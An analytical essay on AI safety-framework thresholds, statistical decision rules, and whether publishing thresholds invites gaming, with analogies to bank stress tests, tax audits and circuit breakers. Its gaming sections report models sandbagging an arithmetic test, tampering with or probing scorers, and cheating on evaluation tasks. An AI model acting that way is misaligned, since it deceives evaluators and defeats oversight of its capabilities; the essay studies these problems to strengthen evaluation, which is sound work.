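A precise threshold can still be set on the wrong measure. The *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* post argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A model might answer MASK's questions honestly and still be dangerous in other ways. The limit was also very lenient, since a model that lied under pressure in 49% of cases would have passed.

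This objection is persuasive for MASK but not for numerical thresholds in general, since a company could choose a better test and a lower limit. Critics could see how weak this criterion was only because xAI had published it.

An average also doesn't show which restricted queries a model answers, or how often it answers each one. A model that answers 3% of them might answer every query 3% of the time. Someone who asked the same question 50 times would then have a 78% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent. Or the model might always answer the same few questions and refuse all the others. Those few could be harmless textbook questions or the hardest steps in making a pathogen, and the result under the criterion would be the same.

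A limit of 1 in 20 can also mean very different things depending on how people use the model. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model's violation rate on harmful chat requests is between 0.00 and 0.02, even when users try to get round its refusals. The rate is 0.30 on AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests to a model working as an agent. These tests cover more than biology and chemistry, so they don't show whether the model met the old criterion.

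A company must also define exactly what its number measures, which can be hard. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is met if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

"Double" looks clear, but Anthropic has had to explain it repeatedly. In the February 2026 version, readers could take it to mean double the progress in AI capabilities or double the productivity of researchers. These are different, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. It now gives an example in which a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient:

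normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement in one year

The doubled rate is 81-fold because it fits two years of progress into one, and each year multiplies the last.

In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed by the same amount, leaving the overall pace constant. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, trying to attach a number to it exposed ambiguities that the phrase "dramatic acceleration" alone would have hidden.

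### Six answers out of 200

Even a well-chosen threshold needs a rule to account for chance in the test results. Suppose a developer adopts xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 (5%) and tests a model on 200 restricted queries. If the model answers six of them, the observed rate is 3%, which seems to pass comfortably.

But the 200 queries are only a sample of the restricted questions that people might ask. With a different 200, the model might have answered two or eleven. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The upper end is the rate p at which a model would give six or fewer answers only 2.5% of the time:

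Σ (k = 0 to 6) C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k) = 0.025

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of 200. The solution is p = 6.4%. The lower end is 1.1%, the rate at which a model would give six or more answers only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, another common method, gives 1.4% to 6.4%. Both intervals include 5%, so the test doesn't show whether the true rate is below the limit.

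Whether the model passes then depends on a rule that xAI's criterion didn't contain.

| Rule for passing | Result for 6 answers in 200 | Most answers that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rate is below 5% | Pass | 9 |
| The whole interval is below 5% | Fail | 3 |
| The interval is not wholly above 5% | Pass | 16 |

The same limit of 1 in 20 could therefore allow anything from 3 to 16 answers. A company that wanted to release its model could choose the most convenient rule after seeing the result, without breaking any published commitment.

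Ignoring sampling error is the simplest rule, but some models over the limit will pass. A model with a true rate of 6% would pass a 200-query test about 23% of the time. Under the strict rule, however, a model with a true rate of 3%, well within the limit, would fail about 85% of the time.

Developers can reduce this drawback by testing the model on more queries. If the model answered 15 of 500 queries, the observed rate would still be 3%, but the upper end of the interval would fall to about 4.9% and the model would pass even the strict rule. A developer that is confident in its safeguards can therefore accept the strict rule and run a larger test, which seems reasonable to ask for a risk as serious as biological weapons.

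The calculation assumes that the queries are independent and representative of what attackers would ask. If the 500 queries were 50 questions, each worded in ten slightly different ways, the test would provide much less information than the interval suggests. The interval also can't correct for a badly chosen set of questions, so a developer has to explain how it chose them.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

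xAI's criteria were unusual, but vague thresholds are common. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at SaferAI, a group that had rated AI companies before, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score with their reasoning, the relevant quotations and a suggested improvement.

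Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that combined its peers' best practices would score much higher in some areas than in others.

| Area | Median score | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Dealing with risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

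Thresholds belong in the last row, where even the combined best practices of twelve companies score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. The researchers found that thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They would accept conditions stated in either words or numbers.

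They also want companies to pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once a model shows that sign. A company might promise, for instance, that if a model scores 80% on a virology test, the model's filters will stop 99% of test attacks. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 was only a safeguard standard, while OpenAI's tiers are closer to signs of danger.

The median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and the researchers often couldn't tell who had the final say.

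The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do, that scoring involves subjective judgement, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with a poorly chosen number could therefore get more credit than it deserves. The ideal behind the criteria comes from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos is also one of the six researchers, so the scores partly measure how far companies agree with the researchers' own view of risk management. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and xAI's June 2026 rewrite, so the scores for those two companies describe documents no longer in force.

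Gaps in the science also partly explain the low marks for risk tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum argues that aviation regulators can set risk limits because they have long records and well-understood failures, while AI has neither. The Forum is probably right, though several of the companies that received these marks belong to it. But these gaps don't explain why a company can't name its tests or its decision-maker.

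### The case for leaving thresholds in words

Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024, and its reasons for stopping are the best available argument against fixed cut-offs. Predefined tests may miss new risks, or may be too cautious compared with the danger the company cares about. Anthropic also found that its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for its board to approve them beforehand. That month it also dropped a rule that testers should use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation, because specific methods can quickly become outdated.

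Tests also saturate, meaning models get so good at them that the scores stop distinguishing one model from another. If every new model scores above 95% on a virology test, they will all pass a cut-off of 80%, whether or not they could help a novice make a weapon. To find that out, the company needs harder tests or trials with people.

A low score can be misleading too. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model. A company that followed its cut-off mechanically might release a model that its own experts believed to be dangerous. A threshold should therefore allow people to act on better evidence when they have it.

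These are good reasons to let a company act more cautiously than its cut-off requires. They are weaker reasons to let it act less cautiously, and hardly justify publishing no cut-off. A developer could require stronger safeguards for any score above 80% and still let its experts require them at 60%.

Judgement has become harder to avoid as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments can still follow rules. Courts, for example, apply standards such as "beyond reasonable doubt" without attaching a number to them. This works reasonably well because the law settles in advance which side must prove its case, and because judges in many courts publish their reasons, which a higher court can reject.

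Developers already use parts of this approach. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible rule for unclear evidence, but OpenAI presents it as an example of its past caution and does not promise to follow it every time. If it made that promise, outsiders would know what should happen when the results are ambiguous.

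In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and warns that safety cases for AI may not become as rigorous as those.

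Anthropic concedes that its standard of a "strong argument" is open to interpretation, since developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the company that makes an argument also judges whether it is strong, so the company needs to put its standard of evidence in writing before the results come in.

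### A threshold with the gaps filled in

The virology example from earlier can show what a more complete threshold might look like. All the details here are invented.

| Element | Common wording | Wording that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model significantly helps novices to make biological weapons | The model gives people with a science degree but no laboratory training significant help with known biological weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
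| Test | Appropriate evaluations | Version 3 of a named test with 500 virology questions, plus a trial with novices if the result is disputed |
| Elicitation | Best efforts | A version of the model without refusal training, with web search and ten attempts per question, of which the best counts |
| Cut-off | None | 80% |
| Decision rule | Overall judgement | If the upper end of the 95% interval reaches 80%, the developer applies the stronger safeguards unless the trial shows no significant help |
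| Decision-maker | The company | A named officer, who publishes the reasons |

Under this rule, a model that scored 77% on 500 questions would need the stronger safeguards because the interval would just reach 80%, while a model that scored 76% would not need them. An outsider with the score could work this out in a minute, and one with access to the test and the model could also check the score.

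Someone still has to decide what counts as significant help in the trial. The developer could commit to this in advance too, by stating how many novices will take part, which harmless stand-in task they will attempt, and how much better the group with the model must do to count as significant help. If the trial were too small to give a clear answer, the safeguards would stay, since the rule lifts them only when the trial shows no significant help. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so the developer would also have to state beforehand how large an effect the trial must be able to rule out.

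## Whether publishing a threshold invites gaming

Outsiders can check a developer's decision against a published threshold as detailed as the one in the hypothetical virology example. But the developer also knows exactly which result it needs, which is the usual argument against publishing such a threshold.

The argument that publishing a threshold invites gaming is weak when the developer set the threshold itself. The developer already knows the test, the cut-off and the decision rule, so keeping them from the public doesn't stop it from gaming them. Secrecy only helps when the information isn't already available to the developer or model being tested, as when a developer faces a regulator's test or a model's training data might include a description of the test.

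How a developer would game a test also depends on what the test measures. Companies want high scores on most tests, but a high score on a test for a dangerous capability brings delays and stronger safeguards, so a developer gaming it would try to make its model look less capable than it is. On a test of safeguards, such as the one for xAI's old limit on answers to restricted queries, the developer would try to make the model look safer than it is.

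### Five ways to game a criterion

Training to the test means improving a model's results on the test questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A developer that had the 200 restricted queries from the earlier example could train its model to refuse those 200 and close variants. The model would pass easily and might still answer thousands of similar queries. The developer needs the test items to do this, because the limit of 1 in 20 doesn't show which queries to train on.

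A developer can also lower a model's score through weak elicitation, which means testing the model in ways that don't bring out its full ability. A model might score 70% on a virology test with one attempt per question and 85% with ten attempts and web search, so a developer that wants a low score can run only the first version. It needs control over how the test is run, but not advance knowledge of the questions. Knowing the cut-off helps a little, because the developer can then judge how much to weaken the test.

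Schools have done something similar. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, studied 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students whose earlier test scores were both available. Schools tended to punish the weaker student more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around exam time, and only in the grades that took the exams. They were apparently keeping weak students out of the exam room, which they could do without seeing the questions.

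A developer does need to know the cut-off to stop just below it. There is good evidence that car companies do this. James Sallee and Joel Slemrod studied American fuel-economy ratings in a 2012 paper, which slides from the University of Chicago (2019) reproduce in part. Taxes on inefficient cars changed at ratings ending in .5. Without the tax, the decimals should have been spread fairly evenly, but far more cars had ratings at or just above .5 than just below it. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

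Because the cut-off was public, carmakers could aim for it and the researchers could catch them doing so. Readers would likewise become suspicious if a developer's models kept scoring 78% or 79% against a public cut-off of 80%, but nobody outside would notice anything odd about those scores if the cut-off were secret. A developer that stays under the cut-off by making its model slightly less dangerous is doing what the cut-off was meant to encourage. It is gaming the cut-off only if it lowers the score without reducing the danger.

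Splitting a release means dividing one large change into several that are each too small to trigger the rule. Suppose a developer must repeat its full evaluation whenever a new version scores at least 5 points higher than the previous one on a quick screening test. It could go from 60% to 84% in six updates of 4 points each without repeating the evaluation. To do this, the developer has to know what counts as one release, which it must know anyway to follow the rule. The remedy is a better-drafted rule, which could compare each version with the last one that went through the full evaluation, much as SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its compute threshold.

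The last problem is that a model may have learned what the test rewards. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that an automated scorer accepts, and a model can learn to satisfy the scorer without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its work. This can happen even if nobody has published anything. The risk depends on how closely the test resembles the training and how much information about the scorer is available to the model.

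A published threshold could lead a model to game a test if the model reads it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2024 that some models deliberately did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead the developer to remove the ability. The researchers gave the models that information during the test. A policy that a model saw once among billions of training documents may have much less effect, but the finding is a reason to be careful about what a model can read during a test.

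| Way of gaming | What it takes | Does a public cut-off help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to the test | The test items, or very similar ones | No |
| Weak elicitation | Control over how the test is run | Slightly |
| Stopping just below the line | The cut-off | Yes |
| Splitting a release | The rule for what counts as one release | Yes, if each part has to stay below it |
| A model that has learned what the test rewards | Knowledge of how the scorer works | Possibly, if the model has read it |

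The wording of a capability threshold, such as "significant help" for people with a science degree, is of little use for these kinds of gaming. Compute thresholds are easier to game because they are numbers that a developer can stay under.

### When announcing a test works better than hiding it

Economists have studied the same question for exams, policing and bank regulation. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Lazear compares a school exam to a road with too few police to watch all of it. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't, drivers slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on the fine and the odds of getting caught.

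In a hypothetical AI example of this reasoning, a regulator worries about ten risk areas but can test only two. Safeguards cost the developer 1 per area, and it pays a penalty of K for each tested area that lacks them.

If the regulator announces the two areas, the developer protects both when K is above 1 and ignores the other eight. If the regulator picks two at random and keeps them secret, each area has a 2 in 10 chance of a test. The expected penalty for leaving an area unprotected is then

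(2/10) × K = 0.2K

The developer will protect an area only if 0.2K is more than 1, which means K must be more than 5. Since every area looks the same to the developer, it protects all ten or none.

| Penalty K | Areas protected if announced | Areas protected if secret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Above 5 | 2 | 10 |

Secrecy is much better when penalties are high and worse when they are moderate. It also works better when the regulator can test more areas. If the regulator could test four areas, secrecy would protect all ten at any penalty above 2.5.

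A regulator can sometimes do better by disclosing part of its plan. Suppose K is 3, so that announcing the two areas protects two and secrecy protects none. The regulator could instead publish a shortlist of five areas and say that it will test two of them. Each listed area then has a 2 in 5 chance of being tested, so the expected penalty is 1.2 and the developer protects all five. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows a related result for policing, that police who want to minimise crime can do well to concentrate their surveillance in occasional bursts.

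Lazear also finds that the best policy depends on how costly it is to comply. For students who find learning hard, he recommends announcing exactly what the test requires. In the example, a developer whose cost is 3 per area would protect areas under a secret test only if the penalty were above 15. At a penalty of 10, it would protect no areas if the test were secret, but would protect the two tested areas if they were announced. At the same penalty, a developer whose cost is 1 per area would protect all ten areas under a secret test.

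It's hard to say whether AI developers face penalties large enough to make secrecy the better choice. If the only penalty were SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, a large developer might well find it cheaper to risk the fine than to protect all ten areas. If failing meant that it couldn't release its model, the penalty would be far larger, and secrecy would look better. The example also assumes that the developer cares only about average costs and that the regulator chooses at random.

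Even in the secret version, the developer knows what it has to do to pass, and the regulator hides only which tests it will use. The example therefore supports hiding the choice of tests in some cases, but gives no reason to hide the standard.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a different kind of secrecy, in which the person being judged doesn't know how much each task will count. In their model, a worker has two tasks and only the worker knows which is easier. A transparent pay scheme gives the worker an incentive to put too much effort into the easy one. If the employer hides which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk will spread effort across both. In some situations in the model, the opaque scheme does better than any transparent one, but it also exposes the worker to more risk.

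In AI, an evaluator might decline to say whether filters against biological misuse or against cyberattacks will count for more. This would encourage a cautious developer to work on both. A developer that cared only about the average result would still favour the cheaper one, because uncertainty about the weights wouldn't bother it. Such uncertainty may bother a large company with many products less than an employee whose salary depends on the outcome.

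Secrecy can also discourage behavior the regulator wants. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether regulators should reveal the models they use to test banks. In their setting, banks game a model they can see, but a hidden model may lead them to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test.

The same thing could happen with an AI release. Suppose a useful model has an 80% chance of passing a secret test. Passing is worth 1 to the developer and failing costs it 5. Submitting the model is worth

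0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

on average, so the developer keeps it back even though it would probably have passed. An easier test could fix this. With an 85% chance of passing, submitting is worth 0.1 and the developer goes ahead, but the easier test would also let through some models that the regulator should have stopped.

Leitner and Williams find that, even when the regulator can adjust the test's difficulty, some disclosure may be the best policy if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a bank that runs short of capital does little damage. An earlier version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2017), finds that a regulator that can choose the pass mark does worse with secrecy if it is sufficiently uncertain about the banks.

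These conditions conflict for AI. Regulators are very uncertain about what new AI systems can do, which favours disclosure, but the damage from a dangerous release could be enormous, which favours secrecy. The model was built for banks and can't be used to determine which consideration is larger.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

American bank regulators have argued for years about whether publishing a threshold invites gaming. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests the largest banks every year against a hypothetical severe recession. It uses 21 models to project each bank's revenues and losses over nine quarters, then calculates how far the bank's capital would fall. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

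Since 2020 the result has helped to decide how much capital a bank must hold. The extra requirement is roughly

starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, it must hold extra capital equal to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank can therefore save a lot of money by looking safer in the test.

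The Fed kept most details of its stress-test models secret to stop banks from gaming the tests. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of the models, according to the Duke University blog post *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it also revealed some equations and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loans. The Fed still maintained in its *Dodd-Frank Act Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2020) that full transparency would have drawbacks.

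On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose opening its models and scenarios to public comment. Banking and business groups sued it anyway that month. Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency* reports that they claimed keeping the models and scenarios secret broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The two sides then paused the case while the Fed prepared its proposals.

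The Fed's board voted 6–1 for the proposals on 24 October 2025. The Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, and its reasons for choosing them. It argued in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) that banks could plan better if they knew how their business would affect their capital requirements. It also expected academics and analysts to help improve the models. Waller (2025), a governor who voted in favour, thought disclosure would build confidence in the fairness of the process.

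Another governor, Stephen Miran, argued that the test had never faced the scrutiny that publication would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. This is a good point, because a secret model can be wrong for years without outsiders knowing. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), which belongs to one of the groups that sued, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also complained about the lack of a meaningful appeals process.

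Michael Barr cast the only vote against. He had already compared full transparency to "handing out ... the test in advance", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, says banks would game the models, and could do so by buying riskier assets where the models underestimate the danger. For example, a bank might expect to lose 8% on some type of loan in a recession while the Fed's model projects 5%. If the bank can see the model, it can move money into those loans and hold too little capital against them. Banks could also temporarily change their balance sheets around the test date, or buy hedges they couldn't maintain in a real crisis.

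Barr also worried about less deliberate effects. Banks might stop investing in their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, and so all miss the same dangers. In public comments, they would object to anything that raised their capital requirements and stay quiet about errors in their favour, so the test would get weaker over time. He also pointed out that the Fed can't take back a published model.

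Barr criticised the proposal for accepting that gaming would increase without estimating by how much. This is a serious gap, but he had no estimate either, so both sides were predicting what banks would do.

In February 2026, the Fed decided to keep existing capital requirements until 2027 while it considered public feedback, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, took this as evidence that the comment process was already making the test stagnate, as he had predicted. However, a one-year pause during a major reform doesn't prove a lasting problem.

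Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. Barr again cast the dissenting vote. The Fed will ask for public input every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the rules also set the models for the 2027 test. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. It expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

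Nobody can yet measure how much gaming the disclosure has caused. Banks had little to gain from gaming the 2026 test, because the Fed had frozen their requirements. The 2027 results should be the first useful evidence, but it will be hard to separate gaming from ordinary changes in what banks own.

The Fed kept secret the models that produced the score, but it published the minimum capital requirement, the formula for the extra requirement and each bank's results. Even Barr didn't want to hide the standard. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), he proposed an alternative to the reforms: fixed capital buffers set in public regulations, separate from the test results, with extra requirements for particular banks where necessary. Applied to AI, his argument supports keeping a regulator's test items and scoring methods private, but not keeping a capability threshold secret.

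The comparison with bank stress tests is limited because the Fed tests banks with its own models, while AI developers mostly write and run their own tests. If a developer keeps its criteria secret, regulators can't see them, but the company being tested still can.

### Tax audits

Section 6103(b)(2) of the Internal Revenue Code lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keep secret the standards it uses to choose which tax returns to audit, and the data behind those standards, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" the assessment or collection of taxes, or the enforcement of tax law. No other law can force the IRS to disclose them in that case.

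The reasoning is close to Lazear's. The IRS can audit only a small share of returns. If people knew that it ignored deductions below a certain share of income, some would claim false deductions just under that level. As long as the rule is secret, they have to worry that any false claim might be caught.

The tax code is public, so taxpayers know what they owe and can appeal if the IRS disagrees, even though they don't know what makes an audit more likely. An AI regulator could likewise publish the standard that every model must meet and hide how it picks models or risk areas for surprise tests. The US government's secret threshold for covered frontier models partly resembles an audit-selection rule, since it determines which models get an early review.

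### Evidence from AI tests

There is clear evidence that publishing test items can ruin an AI test. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a long time one of the main measures of coding ability. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it had lost its value. Frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, while one that writes a different correct fix may fail. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed"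 in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Contamination, in which test problems end up in a model's training data, doesn't require dishonesty. The SWE-bench problems were on the public internet, where developers collect much of their training data. SWE-bench has no threshold, so a threshold didn't cause the contamination.

Contamination can raise a model's score on a test for dangerous capabilities. If a model has memorised the answers to a virology test, for example, the developer may apply safeguards that the model doesn't need, which errs on the side of caution. But contamination also gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a high score, by arguing that the model only remembered the answers. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether that was true.

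How testers count results can matter as much as the test items. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on how runs in which the model cheated were counted, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

To see how much this could affect a release decision, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30.

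| How the tester counts cheating | Score |
|---|---|
| As success | 70% |
| As failure | 50% |
| Leaves those tasks out | 50 of 80, or 62.5% |

With a cut-off of 60%, the model stays below the cut-off only if cheating counts as failure. That rule would be hard to defend on a dangerous-capability test, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. As with the rule for sampling error, the developer should publish its rule for scoring cheating before it sees the results.

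METR also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had tried to learn how the scorer worked. A model that can investigate the scorer during a test may discover details the testers never published, so testers need to protect the scorer as well as any documents about it.

### A public criterion with secret test items

The usual compromise is to publish the threshold, including the name of the test and the cut-off, but keep the test items secret. Secrecy protects well against training to the test when an independent evaluator writes the items. Publishing the cut-off lets outsiders compare it with a published score, even if they can't repeat the test.

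Keeping test items secret does much less to prevent gaming when the developer writes its own test. xAI kept its restricted queries from the public, but xAI itself knew them and was the only party that could have trained a model to refuse them. The compromise works only if someone other than the developer holds the items.

Secret items can also leak. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who found that stronger incentives for high test scores make some teachers more likely to cheat. Some cheat by getting copies of an exam early and teaching students the exact answers. AI evaluators often have to send their questions to a model on the developer's own computers, so the items may stay secret only until the first test unless the developer agrees not to keep or read them.

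FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI mostly keeps private, has had a similar issue. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the original problems and solutions, though Epoch withheld some for checking. Errors can also survive in private tests. In June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all the problems. Public problems can have errors too, as SWE-bench's did, but many more people can look for them.

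Keeping test items secret doesn't prevent weak elicitation either. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, keeps the items for its official ARC-AGI-3 scores private. In September 2026, it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that used features designed by OpenAI. If this had been a test for a dangerous capability, a company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would quote the lower score. Outsiders need to know how the evaluator ran the test, even if they never see the items.

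An evaluator can make contamination easier to spot by publishing some test questions and keeping the rest private. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 public questions and 72% on 200 private ones of the same difficulty. Chance would almost never produce an 18-point gap, so the model was probably exposed to the public questions or very similar ones. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard and the private one hasn't leaked.

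The evaluator eventually has to replace the private questions, and the cut-off may then no longer represent the same standard. If the new questions are harder, a model that scored 82% on the old set might score 76% on the new one and fall below a cut-off of 80%, although the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can run several older models on both sets and adjust the cut-off to match. If it publishes those scores and the adjustment, outsiders can check, without seeing the questions, that the standard hasn't been lowered.

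## Whether publishing a threshold lets people trade on it or manipulate markets

Another argument for secrecy is that a published threshold would help people manipulate markets or profit unfairly. Information about a release decision can be worth a lot of money. If a test result forces a developer to delay a model, the developer's shares may fall, and people who bet on the release date will win or lose.

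The argument that publishing a threshold lets people trade on it or manipulate markets is weak for most AI release criteria. Traders can't change a model's test score by buying or selling shares, and someone who learns the result early can profit from it whether or not the criterion is public.

It is unclear whether any developer or regulator has cited market manipulation as a reason to withhold release criteria. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and the EU Code has similar exceptions. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) connects the timing of Executive Order 14409 with AI companies' plans to go public, but gives no market reason for the secrecy. The market manipulation argument is therefore best treated as an analogy with finance, where regulators publish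 some triggers and stay vague about others.

### Manipulation, insider trading and rushes

Manipulation here means pushing a measured quantity across a known trigger to profit from the result. The manipulator has to know roughly where the trigger is, be able to move the quantity, and gain more from crossing the trigger than it costs to do so.

Insider trading means trading on important information that isn't public, in breach of a duty to the people it came from or to the company's shareholders. An insider needs early access to an evaluation result and a market that will react to it. The insider doesn't need to influence the result, and can profit even if nobody has published the threshold.

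A rush happens when many people act early because they expect a trigger to be reached soon. They need to know or guess where the trigger is and how close it is. Even if everyone acts honestly, together they can cause the problem each is trying to avoid.

### Bonds that convert when a share price falls

The clearest financial example of a trigger that people could manipulate comes from contingent capital, a type of bank bond that turns into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Conversion reduces the bank's debt when it most needs relief. Some economists proposed using the bank's own share price as the trigger for conversion, because it is public and changes constantly.

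Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that such a bond generally leaves the share price without a single consistent value. Suppose an invented bank has $160 million left after paying its other creditors. It has 10 million shares and a contingent bond worth $50 million, which converts into 10 million new shares if the share price falls to $10 or below. The price of a share is then

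without conversion: (160 − 50) / 10 = $11

with conversion: 160 / (10 + 10) = $8

The bond doesn't convert at $11 but does at $8, so whichever of these prices traders expect can turn out to be right. Bondholders would much prefer $8, because their new shares would be worth $80 million instead of the $50 million they are owed. They could therefore profit by selling borrowed shares until the price dropped to $10.

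Other terms can leave no consistent price. If the bank has $140 million and the bond converts into only 2 million shares, the price without conversion is $9, which is low enough to trigger conversion, but the price with conversion is about $11.67, which is too high to trigger it.

The danger may be smaller than Sundaresan and Wang thought. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error that invalidates the first theorem in Sundaresan and Wang's paper, and showed that a single price can exist even when conversion rewards bondholders at shareholders' expense, as in the $160 million example. That example has only one moment of trading, while in a market that trades continuously investors can take a likely conversion into account before it happens. However, Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, summarises evidence of the problem from market experiments.

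Most of the contingent bonds that banks have issued use a capital ratio from the bank's accounts as their trigger, instead of its share price. The bond's public terms state the ratio that triggers conversion. Banks could make this public because traders can't easily move the bank's actual ratio, which doesn't change when they sell its shares. The bank itself has some influence over its accounts, much as a developer has over its own tests.

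### Trading halts

American stock exchanges publish the triggers for their market-wide trading halts, called circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Publishing these levels could cause a rush to sell. Suppose the index is down 6% and an investor needs cash today. The investor might have preferred to wait an hour, but sells immediately for fear of a halt. If enough people do this, their sales push the fall to 7% and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory how halts can make traders trade earlier and so make prices more volatile.

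Later models support the idea. MIT Sloan describes one that compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices are generally lower, and volatility rises sharply as the market approaches the trigger. In an earlier version of this work, Chen (2017) found that the breaker makes the market more likely to reach the trigger. The extra volatility was greater when pessimistic investors held a small share of the wealth.

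Real markets provide much less evidence because they seldom reach the triggers. A research review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reports mixed findings. Most results suggest that any halt is worse than uninterrupted trading because it stops prices from reflecting all available information, though price limits can help society in some cases. The magnet effect is plausible, but these models don't show that exchanges would do better to hide the trigger levels.

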